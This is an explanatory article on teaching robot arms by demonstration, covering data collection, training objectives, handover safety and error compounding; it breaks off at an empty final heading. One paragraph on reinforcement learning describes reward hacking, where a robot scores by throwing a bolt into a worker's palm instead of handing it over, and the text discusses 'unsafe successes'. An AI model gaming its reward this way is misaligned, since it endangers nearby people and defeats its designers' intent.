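# Robots that learn from demonstrations and work with people: how much data they need, and how to deploy them safely

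## Teaching a robot by demonstration: the basic ideas

Learning from demonstration, or imitation learning, is a way to teach a robot a skill without writing the skill as code. A person performs the task, usually many times, while sensors record it. Engineers then train a program on the recordings until it produces similar motions in similar situations. *A Practical Roadmap to Learning from Demonstration for Robotic Manipulators in Manufacturing* (Barekatain, Habibi and Voos, 2024) cites robots that learned to roll dough, wipe boards and grind surfaces this way.

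The recorded demonstrations never cover every situation a robot will meet. When the robot works within reach of a person, some of the situations it wasn't taught to handle can lead to injury.

### An invented job

This section uses an invented example of an ordinary job to explain the vocabulary. A worker sits at an assembly bench, and a robot arm at the side of the bench fetches bolts and screwdrivers from a tray and places them in the worker's hand 400 times a shift.

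At any moment the arm's sensors supply an *observation*: pictures from a camera over the bench and another at the wrist, the angle of each joint, and the opening of the gripper. An *action* is the motion the motors make next, for instance four centimetres to the left. The *policy* is the learned program that turns the observation into the action. It runs in a loop, in which each move changes the scene, the sensors measure the changed scene, and the policy computes the next move. An observation can leave a lot uncertain. For example, the gripper may have closed but missed the bolt. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026) note in *Physical AI* that a closed gripper does not prove a secure grasp, and that an image gives evidence of an object's shape while its weight and friction may stay uncertain.

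A *demonstration* is one recording of the job done correctly, with the observation and the action at every moment. To make one, a person may steer the robot's arm by remote control, which is called *teleoperation*. For example, the person might lower the arm to a tray, grip a bolt, carry it across the bench, wait until a worker's fingers have closed on it, open the gripper, and back the arm away. Passing an object between a robot and a person is called a *handover*. A recording of a handover captures the behaviour of both the person steering the arm and the person receiving the object.

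### Why people teach by showing

One alternative to demonstration is to program the motion by hand. A programmer specifies where the gripper goes, in what order, and what happens when a sensor reading differs from the plan. This suits the single-purpose machines for painting cars or building circuit boards, which still make up most of the robots in use, according to *What “Safe Robot” Means* (Rachman, Lemon and Brady, 2026). It works badly at the invented bench, where the worker's hand is never twice in the same place and may be wearing a glove or already holding a washer. The programmer has to foresee each case and write a rule for it. As Barekatain and colleagues point out, every change in the task or the surroundings means more programming by someone who knows how robot arms move.

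The other alternative is *reinforcement learning*, in which the robot learns by trial and error. Engineers write a reward, a formula that scores what the robot does, and the robot tries out motions and keeps those that score well. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) describes two problems with this. The first is that a reward is hard to design, because the robot can find ways to score well that the engineers didn't intend. For example, if it gets a point for each bolt that ends up in the worker's palm, throwing the bolt scores as well as handing it over. The second is that the robot needs somewhere to practise, and exploratory motions are unsafe next to a seated person.

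Reinforcement learning is sometimes a better choice than demonstration. Gammelli and colleagues suggest it where a good simulator makes attempts easy and harmless, and they warn that imitation may work poorly when the expert is inconsistent. Barekatain and colleagues claim that people with no knowledge of robotics can teach a robot by demonstration. This is true of the person who steers the arm, but someone still has to decide which parts of the job to record, choose a learning method and refine the result, and most of their guide is about those decisions.

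### Copying the actions or inferring the goal

The simplest way to learn from recordings is *behaviour cloning*, which trains a policy to predict the demonstrator's action from the demonstrator's situation. The training software compares the policy's output at a recorded moment with what the demonstrator did, adjusts the policy to shrink the difference, and repeats this many times across all the recordings. This procedure doesn't specify which objects matter or what the actions are for, so the policy can learn any pattern that links observations to actions, including accidental ones. If the demonstrator handed over screwdrivers only while a blue mug stood on the bench, the mug may become part of the policy's cue for handing one over.

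A cloned policy works best in situations like those in the recordings. *Distribution shift* is a difference between the situations in the training data and those the robot meets in use. Some of the difference comes from changes in the surroundings. For example, the demonstrations may have been recorded on a bright morning with a full tray, while the robot works through a dim afternoon with the tray half empty. The policy causes the rest, because each action affects what the cameras record next. A slightly wrong move leads to a slightly unfamiliar view, and small errors can grow. This doesn't happen in a program that labels photographs, since a wrong label on one photograph does not change the next photograph.

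*Inverse reinforcement learning* instead uses the recordings to infer a reward that would explain the demonstrator's behaviour, then looks for a policy that scores well on that reward. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) credits the name behavioural cloning to Bain and Sammut in 1996 and inverse reinforcement learning to Russell in 1998. Gammelli and colleagues illustrate the difference with a drive across a city. A cloned policy may learn to turn right at a certain junction, which doesn't help at a junction the expert never visited, whereas an inferred preference for roads with higher speed limits and fewer stop signs applies on any street. The equivalent at the bench would be to infer that the demonstrator wanted the screwdriver's handle to arrive first. However, many rewards fit the same behaviour. Even a reward of zero for everything fits, because it makes all behaviour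 equally good, including the demonstrator's. Researchers therefore add a criterion for choosing among rewards, such as preferring the one that requires the fewest assumptions beyond the demonstrations, and the result depends partly on that criterion.

### Starting from a pretrained model

For a long time, researchers trained a separate policy for each robot, task and environment. Many teams now start from an existing model. A *vision-language-action model*, or VLA, is a policy built on a pretrained image-and-text model. It takes camera images and an instruction, such as "hand me the short screwdriver", and outputs robot motion. *Vision-Language-Action Models* (Kadam and Parsa, 2026) traces the term to RT-2, a Google DeepMind model that expressed robot actions as text.

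*Pretraining* uses large, varied data, first web images and text, then usually recordings of many robots doing many tasks. *Fine-tuning* continues the training on a small dataset for the task at hand, here bolts and screwdrivers at this particular bench. Fine-tuning is mostly behaviour cloning again, and Kadam and Parsa describe it as the default way to adapt a VLA to a given robot.

Web data seems to help mainly with recognition. The robotics company Physical Intelligence tested which kinds of training data its model π0.5 depended on. According to Kadam and Parsa, recordings from other robots and other places were important in homes the robot had never entered, while web data mainly helped with objects missing from the robot recordings. The web data's effect on overall task success was not statistically significant. This is only one model, but the result makes sense, because a VLA may identify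 an unfamiliar screwdriver from its name alone but be unable to grip it well. High test scores don't prove that a VLA will work in new settings, since some VLAs with near-perfect scores on standard tests fail after small changes to the scene.

### Why robot data is scarce

Nie, Liu and Wang (2026) observe in *Teach and Grow* that language models could be trained on books, code and web pages that people had already written for other purposes, but a record that pairs observations with actions and their physical results does not exist until somebody runs a robot or a simulator. At the invented bench, recording an attempt takes one person at the controls, another in the chair with a hand out, and someone to put the bolt back in the tray before the next attempt.

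Robot datasets are far smaller than those used to train large language and vision-language models. *A Survey on Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) estimates that Open X-Embodiment, a shared pool of more than a million robot recordings from 21 institutions, amounts to about 1/200,000 of the text used for large language models. In *Closing the 100,000 Year "Data Gap" in Robotics*, Goldberg (2025) estimates that a person would need around 100,000 years to read and view the data behind a large vision-language model, while the largest teleoperated robot dataset he knew of held about one year. *PrimeSim* (2026) describes a larger collection of 30,110 hours from 22 robot platforms, some of it from simulation. That is nearly three and a half years of continuous running, still about 29,000 times less than Goldberg's 100,000 years.

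Goldberg doubts that simulation or internet video will close the gap soon. Simulators handle flying and walking well, but gripping depends on friction and tiny deformations at the point of contact, where an error of less than a millimetre can make a robot drop a glass of water. Internet video shows plenty of people handling objects, but nobody can yet reliably recover their exact finger motion in three dimensions. He would rather put robots to useful work and record what they do. His example is Ambi Robotics, a company he co-founded, whose package-sorting machines gathered 22 years of data in four years, though the data cover a narrow range of tasks. Other developers are already using video. According to Kadam and Parsa, NVIDIA used 20,000 hours of first-person video for GR00T N1.7.

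### What the recordings leave out

Nie and colleagues stress that physical conditions multiply, so demonstrations that cover each condition can still miss many combinations. Suppose a workbench has six tray layouts, five kinds of lighting, four worker postures and ten tools. Ten well-chosen demonstrations can show each of these at least once, but showing every combination takes 1,200, and a second worker doubles that number. A policy does not need to see them all, because it can often handle cases that fall between those it was shown. However, no one can tell from the recordings alone which cases it will handle.

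*RESample* (2025) reports that large imitation datasets also consist mostly of successes and rarely include a recovery. A policy trained on 500 smooth handovers has no example to follow when the bolt slips halfway across the bench. *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (2026) notes that real failures in robot manipulation can be costly or unsafe to collect. Recording a failed handover could mean letting the robot hit someone's wrist, so people are less likely to have demonstrated a recovery the more dangerous the situation is.

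A human partner adds situations that no one planned. Barekatain and colleagues explain that the course of a collaborative task depends on what the partner does, so the robot has to predict the partner's intention, and the teacher has to demonstrate safe behaviour as well as the task. At the bench, a worker who opens a hand may be asking for the next bolt or just stretching. The worker may take hold of the screwdriver and then turn to answer a colleague without pulling it free. Unlike trays and lamps, the worker can also adapt to the robot, and after a week with the arm may start to reach early, which puts a hand where none of the recordings has one.

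### Failing the task and hurting someone

When a robot hands objects to a worker, task failure and injury can each occur without the other. If the robot drops a bolt back into the tray, it fails the task, but the worker only loses a few seconds. If it delivers a screwdriver on time and into the right hand but blade first, it completes the handover and cuts the worker.

Ordinary tests of robot policies mainly measure whether the robot completes the task. In *SafeStage*, Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) give the example of a robot told to move a coffee can onto a plate while a bottle rests on top of the can. The robot lifts the can, the bottle falls, and the can reaches the plate, which counts as a success under the usual test. They call this an unsafe success. They also warn that a policy can look safe because it rarely acts, or because it fails before it reaches the risky part of the task.

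Simulated robots often complete tasks unsafely. *SafeVLA-Bench* (Fan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) added safety checks to two existing sets of simulated tasks. Fifteen policies that completed more than 90% of their tabletop tasks still broke a safety condition in 18–28% of runs, and in kitchen tasks 38–56% of the successful runs broke one. The simulated scenes contain no people, and pushing a nearby object by more than five millimetres can count as a violation, so these figures are not injury rates. They do show that a success rate is not a measure of safety.

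Even a robot with a good success rate makes many errors when it repeats a job all day. Rachman and colleagues calculate that a robot making 10,000 movements a day, and acting as intended 99% of the time, makes 100 mistakes a day, which could be costly in a factory and deadly in a hospital. At the invented bench, a 99% success rate over 400 handovers leaves four failures a shift. The rate would be the same whether all four were dropped bolts or one put a blade against a worker's knuckle. Safety sometimes requires a failure. When the cameras cannot show where the worker's fingers are, the arm should usually stop, and a handover that stops halfway counts as failed.

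## Recording the demonstrations

Training cannot recover a signal that nobody recorded. If the recordings at the invented bench contain no measure of how hard the worker pulled on the bolt, the policy has to learn from pictures alone when to let go. The recording method determines much of what the robot will lack, and how many recordings a team can make. People usually record demonstrations by guiding the arm by hand, steering it remotely, carrying a gripper without a robot, or filming their own hands at work.

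### Guiding the arm by hand

In *kinesthetic teaching*, a person takes hold of the robot arm and moves it through the task while sensors in the joints record the angles. The robot can reach every recorded position because it has already been there. Touch and force sensors can also record the contact. *A Survey on Imitation Learning for Contact-Rich Tasks in Robotics* (Tsuji, Kato and colleagues, 2025) describes a door-opening dataset that combines hand-guiding with a touch sensor and a wrist camera.

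They also warn that when a person teaches through a robot, the robot's own dynamics can interfere with skilled movement. For example, a heavy arm resists the quick turn that brings a screwdriver's handle to the front. A second drawback is that the teacher's hands and sleeves appear in the camera images but won't be there when the robot works alone. Hand-guiding needs no extra device if the arm lets a person push it. It suits short motions that need few recordings and depend more on position or force than on what the cameras show.

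### Steering the arm remotely

Teleoperation keeps the teacher out of the camera's view. In a *leader-follower* system, the operator moves one arm, the leader, and the working arm, the follower, copies it. Some of these systems also send contact forces back, so the operator feels when the follower touches something. Tsuji and colleagues explain that such a system can record the operator's force along with the position. Two well-known designs, GELLO and ALOHA, give precise control, according to *FastUMI-100K* (2025), but their recordings are tied to one robot and need a device-specific conversion before another robot can use them.

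The *3D mouse*, a knob that the operator pushes and twists to move the gripper, is a simpler device, but it is slow. In *Universal Manipulation Interface*, Chi, Xu and colleagues (2024) counted the demonstrations that the same operator recorded in 15 minutes with each of three methods. The 15 minutes included time lost to resetting the scene and to robot faults. A handheld gripper was more than three times as fast as the 3D mouse for putting a cup on a saucer. The operator also tried tossing objects into bins, and recorded no successful demonstrations of that task with the 3D mouse.

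*Xiaomi-Robotics-1* (2026) describes teleoperation as slow, costly and tied to hardware, and adds that the data tend to repeat a narrow range of tasks and places. The advantage is that the data don't have to be converted to suit the robot, because the pictures come from its own cameras and the actions are ones its motors carried out. Teleoperation also suits the bench because the seated worker reacts to a real robot arm coming towards them. That makes it the natural choice for the final, smaller set of recordings of the handover itself, even if a team collects most of its data another way.

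### Carrying a gripper without a robot

The *Universal Manipulation Interface*, or UMI, is a 3D-printed gripper that a person holds and closes with a trigger. A wide-angle camera on top films the gripper's fingers and the scene in front of them. Software works out the gripper's path from the video and the camera's motion sensors, and uses markers on the fingers to measure how far the gripper is open. Chi and colleagues report that the parts cost $73 for the gripper and $298 for the camera and accessories. The robot later carries the same fingers and camera in the same position, so its pictures look almost identical to those in the demonstrations.

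On the cup task, an operator using a UMI worked at 48% of the speed of a bare hand. Three people recorded 1,400 demonstrations in 30 places (homes, offices, restaurants and outdoor spots) in 12 person-hours, or about 31 seconds per demonstration. Moving a robot arm between that many places would have taken longer.

A UMI recording contains no information about the robot, such as how far it can reach, so Chi and colleagues discard recordings that the intended robot couldn't follow. When they ran the cup policy on a second model of robot arm, it succeeded in 18 of 20 trials, and both failures came from joints reaching the end of their range. *RUMI* (2026) does this check during recording. The operator wears a headset that displays a virtual copy of the robot over the scene, and can see immediately when the robot can't reach a pose.

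In a UMI recording, the images line up with the motion, but a real robot's cameras, computer and motors add delays. Chi and colleagues measured these delays and sent commands early to compensate. The same tossing policy landed 105 of 120 objects in the right bin with this correction and 69 without it.

The tracking was also off by 6.1 millimetres and 3.5 degrees on average, which is good enough for putting a bolt in a palm but may not be for pushing one into a tight hole. The wrist camera gives no outside view of the scene, so the recording may miss a worker who has turned away.

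Newer versions of UMI need less setup. Yang and Sethi (2026), in *UMI-Live for In-The-Wild Bimanual Robotics Data Collection*, built a two-handed system that carries its own computer and sensors and needs no calibration at each new site. Two VLAs fine-tuned on its data succeeded in 10 of 10 and 8 of 10 trials, but on only one pick-and-place task. According to *HIL-UMI* (2026), another version, HiFi-UMI, showed that handheld data alone can work nearly as well as real-robot teleoperation data in the last stage of training. UMI suits tasks where the robot must cope with many rooms and objects, or where the motion is too quick for teleoperation. It suits handovers less well, because the partner sees a person holding the gripper and may reach out less cautiously than they would towards a machine.

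### Filming human hands

First-person video needs only a head-mounted camera, worn by someone doing their usual work. *EgoScale* (Zheng, Niu and colleagues, 2026) used 20,854 hours of it, most of it from homes, factories, shops and schools. The people filmed move at full speed and do far more kinds of tasks than anyone would set up in a laboratory. But because no robot took part, software has to estimate the hand's motion from the images, and *EgoScale* describes these estimates as noisy. The video also doesn't record forces. It is best suited to pretraining, followed by training on a smaller set of robot recordings.

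The difficulty is that a hand has five fingers and a typical gripper has two jaws. The Qwen team, in *Qwen-RobotManip Technical Report* (2026), closes this gap in several steps. The software first invents a single "virtual finger" opposite the thumb, placed between two real fingertips:

virtual finger = 0.7 × index fingertip + 0.3 × middle fingertip

The midpoint between the thumb and the virtual finger sets the gripper's position, and the distance between them sets how far its jaws open. The jaws close along the line between the thumb and the virtual finger, and the direction from wrist to fingertips helps determine the gripper's direction of approach.

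Next the software erases the person's arm from the video, fills in the background and draws a robot in its place. It tries to place the robot's base where the arm could have followed most of the path. The team did this for 15 two-armed robots, turning 1,933 hours of human video into 24,808 hours of synthetic robot data. They also slowed the motion by a factor of 1.7 to 4, because people handle objects much faster than teleoperated robots do.

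This conversion loses some of the skill. A person can roll a screwdriver between the fingertips while the thumb and the virtual finger hardly move, and a two-jaw gripper has no equivalent motion. The edited video also misrepresents contact, because the robot appears to hold a bolt that was moved by the friction of skin. Zheng and colleagues keep more of the finger motion by converting it to a robot hand with 22 joints. They then link the human motion to what the robot can do by adding about 50 hours of recordings of people and 4 hours of a teleoperated robot, doing similar tasks in scenes and from viewpoints that match.

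### What makes a demonstration good or bad

A useful set of demonstrations is consistent, meaning that similar situations lead to similar actions. Suppose one operator carries the bolt to the left of a mug and another carries it to the right. Both are correct, but a simple policy that minimises its average squared error will steer between the two paths and hit the mug. Chi and colleagues met the same problem with a cup whose handle pointed straight away from the robot, where turning it either way was equally good. They used a type of policy that can represent several alternatives, and point out that adding demonstrators adds alternatives.

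A policy trained on recordings of a task done in several orders may still fail to learn them all. In *Learning to Assist*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) recorded people assembling a small chair with a robot's help. People started with the seat in some recordings and the back in others. The data were balanced between the two orders, yet a policy trained only on this task succeeded in one of them. A pretrained VLA, fine-tuned on the same number of recordings, succeeded in both. At the bench, it is sensible to record every order the worker might choose, and to agree on one way of doing whatever only the robot decides, such as which side of the mug to pass.

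An operator who is good at the job may still be bad with the device, as in the failed tosses with the 3D mouse. Hesitations and second grabs end up in the data, and behaviour cloning copies them. Barekatain and colleagues suggest recording a simple sequence in one go, but splitting a difficult job into parts and demonstrating each part separately, including what to do when an attempt fails. Splitting the job takes the teacher longer, but it lets them practise and repeat the hard part, which at the bench is probably the moment of release.

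That moment also depends on force. A person handing over a screwdriver lets go only after feeling the other person take its weight. Tsuji and colleagues note that pictures don't measure force directly, and that the hand or gripper often hides the point of contact. Force feedback in a leader arm, or sensors in a tool or glove, can provide some of the missing information. UMI's soft fingers help a little, because how much they deform indirectly shows how hard they squeeze. The robot that uses the data must also be able to yield to force, and Barekatain and colleagues point out that many stiff industrial arms need an added force sensor to do this.

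Chi and colleagues measured how much the quality of a recording can affect a robot's performance. They had 305 demonstrations of the cup task from two people, and the policy they trained on the full wide-angle pictures succeeded in 20 of 20 trials. When they cropped the same pictures to a 69-degree view, comparable to an ordinary camera's, and trained again, the new policy succeeded in 11 of 20. Both policies started from the same arrangements of cup and saucer, and a difference of nine trials is unlikely to be due to chance. The cup was sometimes outside the narrow view, but the robot also moved jerkily when the cup was visible. Chi and colleagues suspect that the missing context made the demonstrators' actions look inconsistent during training. The experiment varied only the camera's view, so it doesn't measure how much a clumsy operator would reduce the success rate.

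Faults in the recording equipment are easy to miss because the video still looks fine. The robot's measured movement should coincide with the command or follow it, but a clock error or lost data can make the movement appear to come first. When the Qwen team checked public datasets for this problem, they found it in 81% of the episodes in one subset and discarded those episodes.

### Recording a shared task

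To record teamwork, Xu and colleagues seated one person at a table as the partner while a second person steered the robot arm with a 3D mouse. One camera filmed the scene and another was at the robot's wrist. In *Robotic Assistant* (An, Yang and Katzschmann, 2025), the operator wore motion-capture gloves, and software converted their hand movements into movements of a robot arm and hand. In one task, the partner pointed at one of two cubes and the operator made the robot pick it up. In a second task, the robot passed a cube to the partner.

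An and colleagues recorded the robot's state, the camera pictures and the commands during each trial. Afterwards they lined up the streams at ten frames a second and added an instruction, an estimate of the partner's hand position and a label for the object the partner wanted. The policy's errors fell slightly when they trained it to predict the hand position and the wanted object as well as the action.

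The operator can easily act on information that the robot doesn't have. Xu and colleagues assume that the robot's current observation is enough to tell what the partner intends. If the partner mutters "not yet" and the operator waits, a policy with no microphone input cannot learn what prompted the wait. It is safer if the operator watches only the robot's camera images and the partner works as usual, without giving spoken directions.

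Two studies of paired robots used people in place of robots for some demonstrations. *Duet* (2026) first recorded two people doing the work together, then fine-tuned the policy on teleoperated robots, which reduces the robot time needed to teach coordination. In *Robots that Collaborate* (2026), a person stood in for the second robot, and the researchers altered the person's colour and texture in the images so that the policy wouldn't rely on how a human looks. At the bench, altering the images this way would be a mistake if it hid the worker's hand, since the robot needs to see the hand to know when to deliver the bolt.

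### Whether to cut the pauses

Teams usually clean their recordings before training. Xiaomi's team removed idle segments from the robot data used in its second stage of training, to keep the model from learning "uninformative or noisy signals." This makes sense when a robot works alone, because a pause is often just the operator thinking, and a policy that copies it may stop for no reason. Xu and colleagues cite earlier work in which a policy could pause indefinitely because the images before and after the pause looked alike.

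In a shared task, the same step could delete part of the skill. Suppose the arm at the bench holds out a bolt and keeps still for eight seconds while the worker finishes tightening the last one. A filter based only on the robot's motion would remove those eight seconds. The remaining recording would show the arm arriving and promptly letting go, with no example of waiting for a busy worker. This is an inference, because *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* does not study collaboration or test the filter on handovers. It is consistent with Xu and colleagues' finding that extra recordings of waiting made their robot less likely to start a handover too early, although they did not eliminate the problem. The team later used waiting positions from the demonstrations to hold the robot back.

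A better filter would remove pauses in which the operator adjusts their grip on the controls but keep those in which the robot waits for its partner. The Qwen team makes a related exception when it removes long static stretches, keeping important moments such as the gripper closing. A team that starts from a model trained on filtered data can still include the waiting in its own recordings if it doesn't apply the same filter to them. It can also train one policy with the pauses and one without, and count how often each moves too soon.

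### What to vary and what to log

For the bench, a recording plan could use this checklist.

Vary:

- The partner, including height, handedness, gloves and sleeves. An and colleagues' robot completed only 1 of 10 trials with a partner who was not in its training data.
- The partner's timing. Some should reach early, some late, and some should open a hand without wanting anything.
- The tools, the tray layout, the lighting and the clutter, in combination as well as one at a time.
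- The arm's starting position and its path to the hand, which also matters if a safety filter will later push the robot off its usual route.
- The length of the wait, from none to longer than feels comfortable.

Log:

- The command and the measured movement as separate streams, with timestamps from one clock.
- Force at the wrist or fingers, and the gripper's opening.
- The partner's hand position, the object they wanted, and the moment they were ready for it.
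- The reason for each pause.
- An anonymous code for the operator and the partner, and the exact camera and gripper setup.
- Near misses, even when the handover succeeded. A blade that passed close to a knuckle should have its own label and stay out of the examples to copy.
- Recoveries, such as a slipped bolt, a withdrawn hand or a partner who takes hold and then doesn't pull. Chi and colleagues did this for a dish-washing robot by adding ketchup to a plate partway through and recording how the demonstrator went back to wiping. At the bench, stage these cases slowly with a blunt tool, and start the training segment after the mistake so that the policy copies only the recovery.

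## Training the policy, and why small errors grow

Training adjusts the numbers inside a neural network until its output resembles what the demonstrators did. Training compares the two only in situations the demonstrators encountered, so a policy can have a tiny training error and still fail most of its runs.

### The training objective

Behaviour cloning searches for the policy π that makes the following sum as large as possible:

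sum over all recorded moments of log π(a | o)

Here o is the observation at a recorded moment, a is the action the demonstrator took, and π(a | o) is the probability the policy gives that action after that observation (strictly a probability density, because motions vary continuously). Training makes the recorded actions as probable as possible. The logarithm makes the penalty large when the policy gives almost no probability to a recorded action. *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* uses the same objective, but adds the written instruction to the observation and replaces the single action with a short sequence of actions.

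The sum gives every moment the same weight. In a ten-second handover recorded ten times a second, the release of the screwdriver may take up five of the 100 moments, so a policy can score well overall and still get the release wrong. The sum also covers only recorded moments, so the policy's behaviour one centimetre to the side of every recorded path doesn't directly affect its score.

### Why the average action fails

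The arithmetic for the mug at the bench shows why a policy trained on squared error steers between two correct paths. If half the demonstrations pass the mug 10 cm to the left (−10) and half pass it 10 cm to the right (+10), the average squared error of a single output m is

½(m + 10)² + ½(m − 10)² = m² + 100

The error is smallest at m = 0, which sends the arm straight into the mug. Passing safely on the left, at m = −10, gives an error of 200, twice as large. More data doesn't help, because 10,000 demonstrations split evenly between the two sides have the same average as ten.

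The training objective reduces to squared error when the policy can express only one action plus a fixed amount of scatter around it. A policy that could represent both paths would do best on the same objective by giving half its probability to each side. The solution is therefore to keep the objective and use such a policy, which picks one path each time it runs.

### Turning noise into one valid motion

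A *flow-matching* policy starts from a random number and moves it in steps until it becomes a valid action. Each training example works as follows:

1. Take a recorded action a, and draw a random number z from a bell curve centred on zero.
2. Pick a time τ between 0 and 1 and mix the two: x = τa + (1 − τ)z. At τ = 0 the mixture is pure noise, and at τ = 1 it is the recorded action.
3. Give the network x, τ and the observation, and train it to output a − z, the velocity that carries the noise to the action in a straight line.

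To produce a motion, *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* starts from pure noise and takes five steps, which move τ from 0 to 1. At each step, it computes the velocity and adds 0.2 times that velocity to x.

The mug example shows why the result avoids the middle. Suppose the network is perfectly trained, the noise has a standard deviation of one centimetre, and the random start happens to be 1.0. The five steps then move x like this:

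1.0 → 0.8 → 3.1 → 5.4 → 7.7 → 10.0

At the start, x is pure noise and could belong to either path, so the network's best output is an average that points towards the middle. After one step x is 0.8, and a mixture with that value is about 150 times more likely to contain the right-hand path than the left-hand one, so the velocity then points right. A start of −1.0 ends at −10 by the same arithmetic. The network still averages at every step, but only over the actions that could have produced the current mixture. A real action contains many numbers, and the procedure processes them all at once.

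Xiaomi's team trained more often on the noisier mixtures. In the mug example, those are the ones where the choice of side happens.

Van den Bogert, Linkowski and Fazeli (2025), in *GrOMP*, train a *diffusion* policy for precise assembly tasks such as threading a nut. They add noise to recorded actions and train a network to predict the noise. When the robot runs, the policy starts from random values and removes the predicted noise over several steps to produce an action.

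The ability to handle cases like the mug, where there are two good ways around, may not be the main reason diffusion policies do well. Pan, Anantharaman and colleagues (2025), in *Much Ado About Noising*, compared these policies with ordinary regression on 28 benchmarks and dispute several popular explanations. They credit the combination of adding noise during training and computing the action in several supervised steps. Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?*, also found that the diffusion policies they trained rarely produced clearly different actions for the same situation. A team that switches to diffusion should still check whether its robot passes the mug on both sides.

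### Action chunks and the execution horizon

Most current policies output an *action chunk*, a short sequence of future motions. The *execution horizon* is the number of those motions the robot carries out before it checks its cameras again. Until then it runs *open-loop*, meaning that new camera images can't change what it does. The assembly robot in *GrOMP* carries out four motions per chunk. *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (Zeng, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) reports that leading systems run open-loop for as long as half a second to a second.

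Chunks let the robot keep moving while the network computes the next actions. They also help it stay on one side of the mug. A flow-matching policy draws fresh noise each time it computes an action, so if it recomputes at every step, the robot may start to the left and then turn right.

Executing actions in chunks makes the robot slower to react. With an execution horizon of 12 steps at ten steps a second, the arm may not respond until 1.2 seconds after a worker pulls a hand away. A chunk can also commit the arm to a handover before the worker is ready.

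Success rates usually peak at intermediate execution horizons. The poor results at very long horizons are easy to explain, but those at very short horizons are more surprising because, as Zeng and colleagues point out, the best robots in reinforcement learning and model-based control replan as fast as they can.

### The arithmetic of a long task

The usual explanation is that fewer decisions leave fewer chances to go wrong. Take a task that lasts 5.5 minutes at ten steps a second, which makes 3,300 steps. If each step has a 0.1% chance of an error from which the robot cannot recover, the chance of finishing is

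0.999³³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.037

and 3.7% of runs succeed. With chunks of 12 the policy makes only 275 decisions. If each chunk has the same 0.1% chance of an unrecoverable error, the result is

0.999²⁷⁵ ≈ 0.76

and 76% of runs succeed.

The calculation assumes that errors are independent, that the robot never recovers from one, and that a chunk of 12 motions is no more likely to go wrong than a single motion. None of these assumptions holds in practice. Errors cluster; for example, a poor grip on the screwdriver makes the next mistake more likely. At the same average error rate, clustered errors fall in fewer runs, so more runs succeed than the formula predicts. Robots also recover from many small slips.

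The whole gain in this comparison comes from assuming that each decision has the same chance of error, whether it predicts one motion or a chunk of 12. A longer prediction can be harder, because the last motion in the chunk depends on a picture that is more than a second old. If a chunk carries the risk of 12 separate steps, its chance of error is about 1.2%, and the success rate drops back to 3.7%.

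### Why cost can grow with the square of the task's length

A result that Ross and Bagnell published in 2010 drops the assumption of independence. van den Bogert and colleagues restate it as

J(π) ≤ J(π*) + εT²

J is the expected total cost over a task of T steps, where each step costs between 0 and 1. π is the learned policy and π* is the demonstrator. ε is the rate at which the policy's action differs from the demonstrator's in the situations the demonstrator encounters.

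The proof follows the robot to its first error. Until then the robot has done exactly what the demonstrator would have done, so it is still in the demonstrator's situations and the error rate ε still applies. The chance that the first error falls on a given step is therefore at most ε, taking the rate as equal across steps. After the error the robot may be somewhere unfamiliar, where the training error guarantees nothing. The proof assumes the worst, a cost of 1 at every remaining step, and at most T steps remain. Each of the T steps thus adds at most ε × T to the expected cost, and together they add at most εT². (Counting the remaining steps exactly gives about half as much.)

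When a program labels T photographs, its errors don't build on each other, and it makes εT errors on average. Doubling the number of photographs doubles the expected errors, while doubling the length of a robot's task quadruples the bound. With an error rate of 0.1% over 100 photographs or steps, the program makes 0.1 errors on average, and the bound for the robot is 10.

Over 3,300 steps, the bound is 10,890 failures. A robot that failed at every step would fail only 3,300 times, so the bound guarantees nothing for the 5.5-minute task. A robot that can get back to a familiar situation will do much better than this worst case.

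### When actions are continuous

The bound counts an action as an error unless it matches the demonstrator's exactly. That makes sense for a chess move, but not for a gripper movement, where moving 4.01 cm counts as an error if the demonstrator moved 4.00 cm. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, show that a learner can get ever closer to a smooth function as examples accumulate and still almost never match it exactly, in which case ε is 1 and the bound is useless.

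The obvious repair is to measure how large each error is. Simchowitz and colleagues prove that small errors can then grow exponentially with the length of the task, even under conditions that look easy:

- The demonstrator and the physical system are smooth and contain no randomness.
- The system is stable. The effect of a nudge fades exponentially, both when the demonstrator is in control and when nobody is.
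- The learner has only the recordings. It does not know how the system responds to commands and cannot practise on it.
- The learned policy is smooth, depends only on the current state, and adds the same randomness everywhere, if it adds any.

Under these conditions they construct a family of problems in which the error on the demonstrator's own situations can be small. Yet for every method of learning such a policy, at least one problem in the family produces an expected cost that grows in proportion to

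1.05ᴴ × (training error)

where H is the number of steps, until the cost reaches a ceiling that depends on how smooth the policy is. The factor 1.05ᴴ is about 130 after 100 steps and about 17,000 after 200, which is 20 seconds at ten steps a second. The result covers inverse reinforcement learning as well as behaviour cloning, provided that the method uses no further interaction with the system.

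A simplified calculation shows how this can happen. Let x be the gripper's sideways distance from the demonstrated path, and suppose x shrinks by 10% a step when the policy doesn't respond to it, so that the next x is 0.9x. If the policy has learned a slightly wrong response that pushes the gripper outwards by 0.15x, the next x becomes 1.05x, and a deviation of one millimetre grows to 13 centimetres in 100 steps. This fault barely affects the training score, because x is almost always zero in the recordings and so the wrong push is almost always zero too.

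The proof uses pairs of systems, each with its own demonstrator. Each demonstrator keeps its own system stable but would destabilise the other, and the recordings don't contain enough information to determine which system the learner is controlling. Any policy of the permitted kind that imitates well makes one of the two systems unstable. A policy that does nothing would keep both stable, but it wouldn't imitate the demonstrator.

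Simchowitz and colleagues prove that when a system is unstable on its own, like a broom balanced on a palm, no method that learns only from ordinary recordings can avoid exponential error growth in the worst case. But if the demonstrations spread widely enough around the usual path, even simple behaviour cloning avoids the problem.

These are worst cases, and the theorem doesn't establish that a robot arm at a bench behaves this badly. When Simchowitz and colleagues simulated their hard, stable system, a policy trained on squared error drifted badly, a diffusion policy drifted less, and executing chunks of four or eight actions helped further. The demonstrator had only one way of acting, so the diffusion policy's advantage cannot have come from representing several ways of acting. Sending no commands eventually beat every learned policy, because the system settled by itself.

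### Longer chunks or noisier demonstrations

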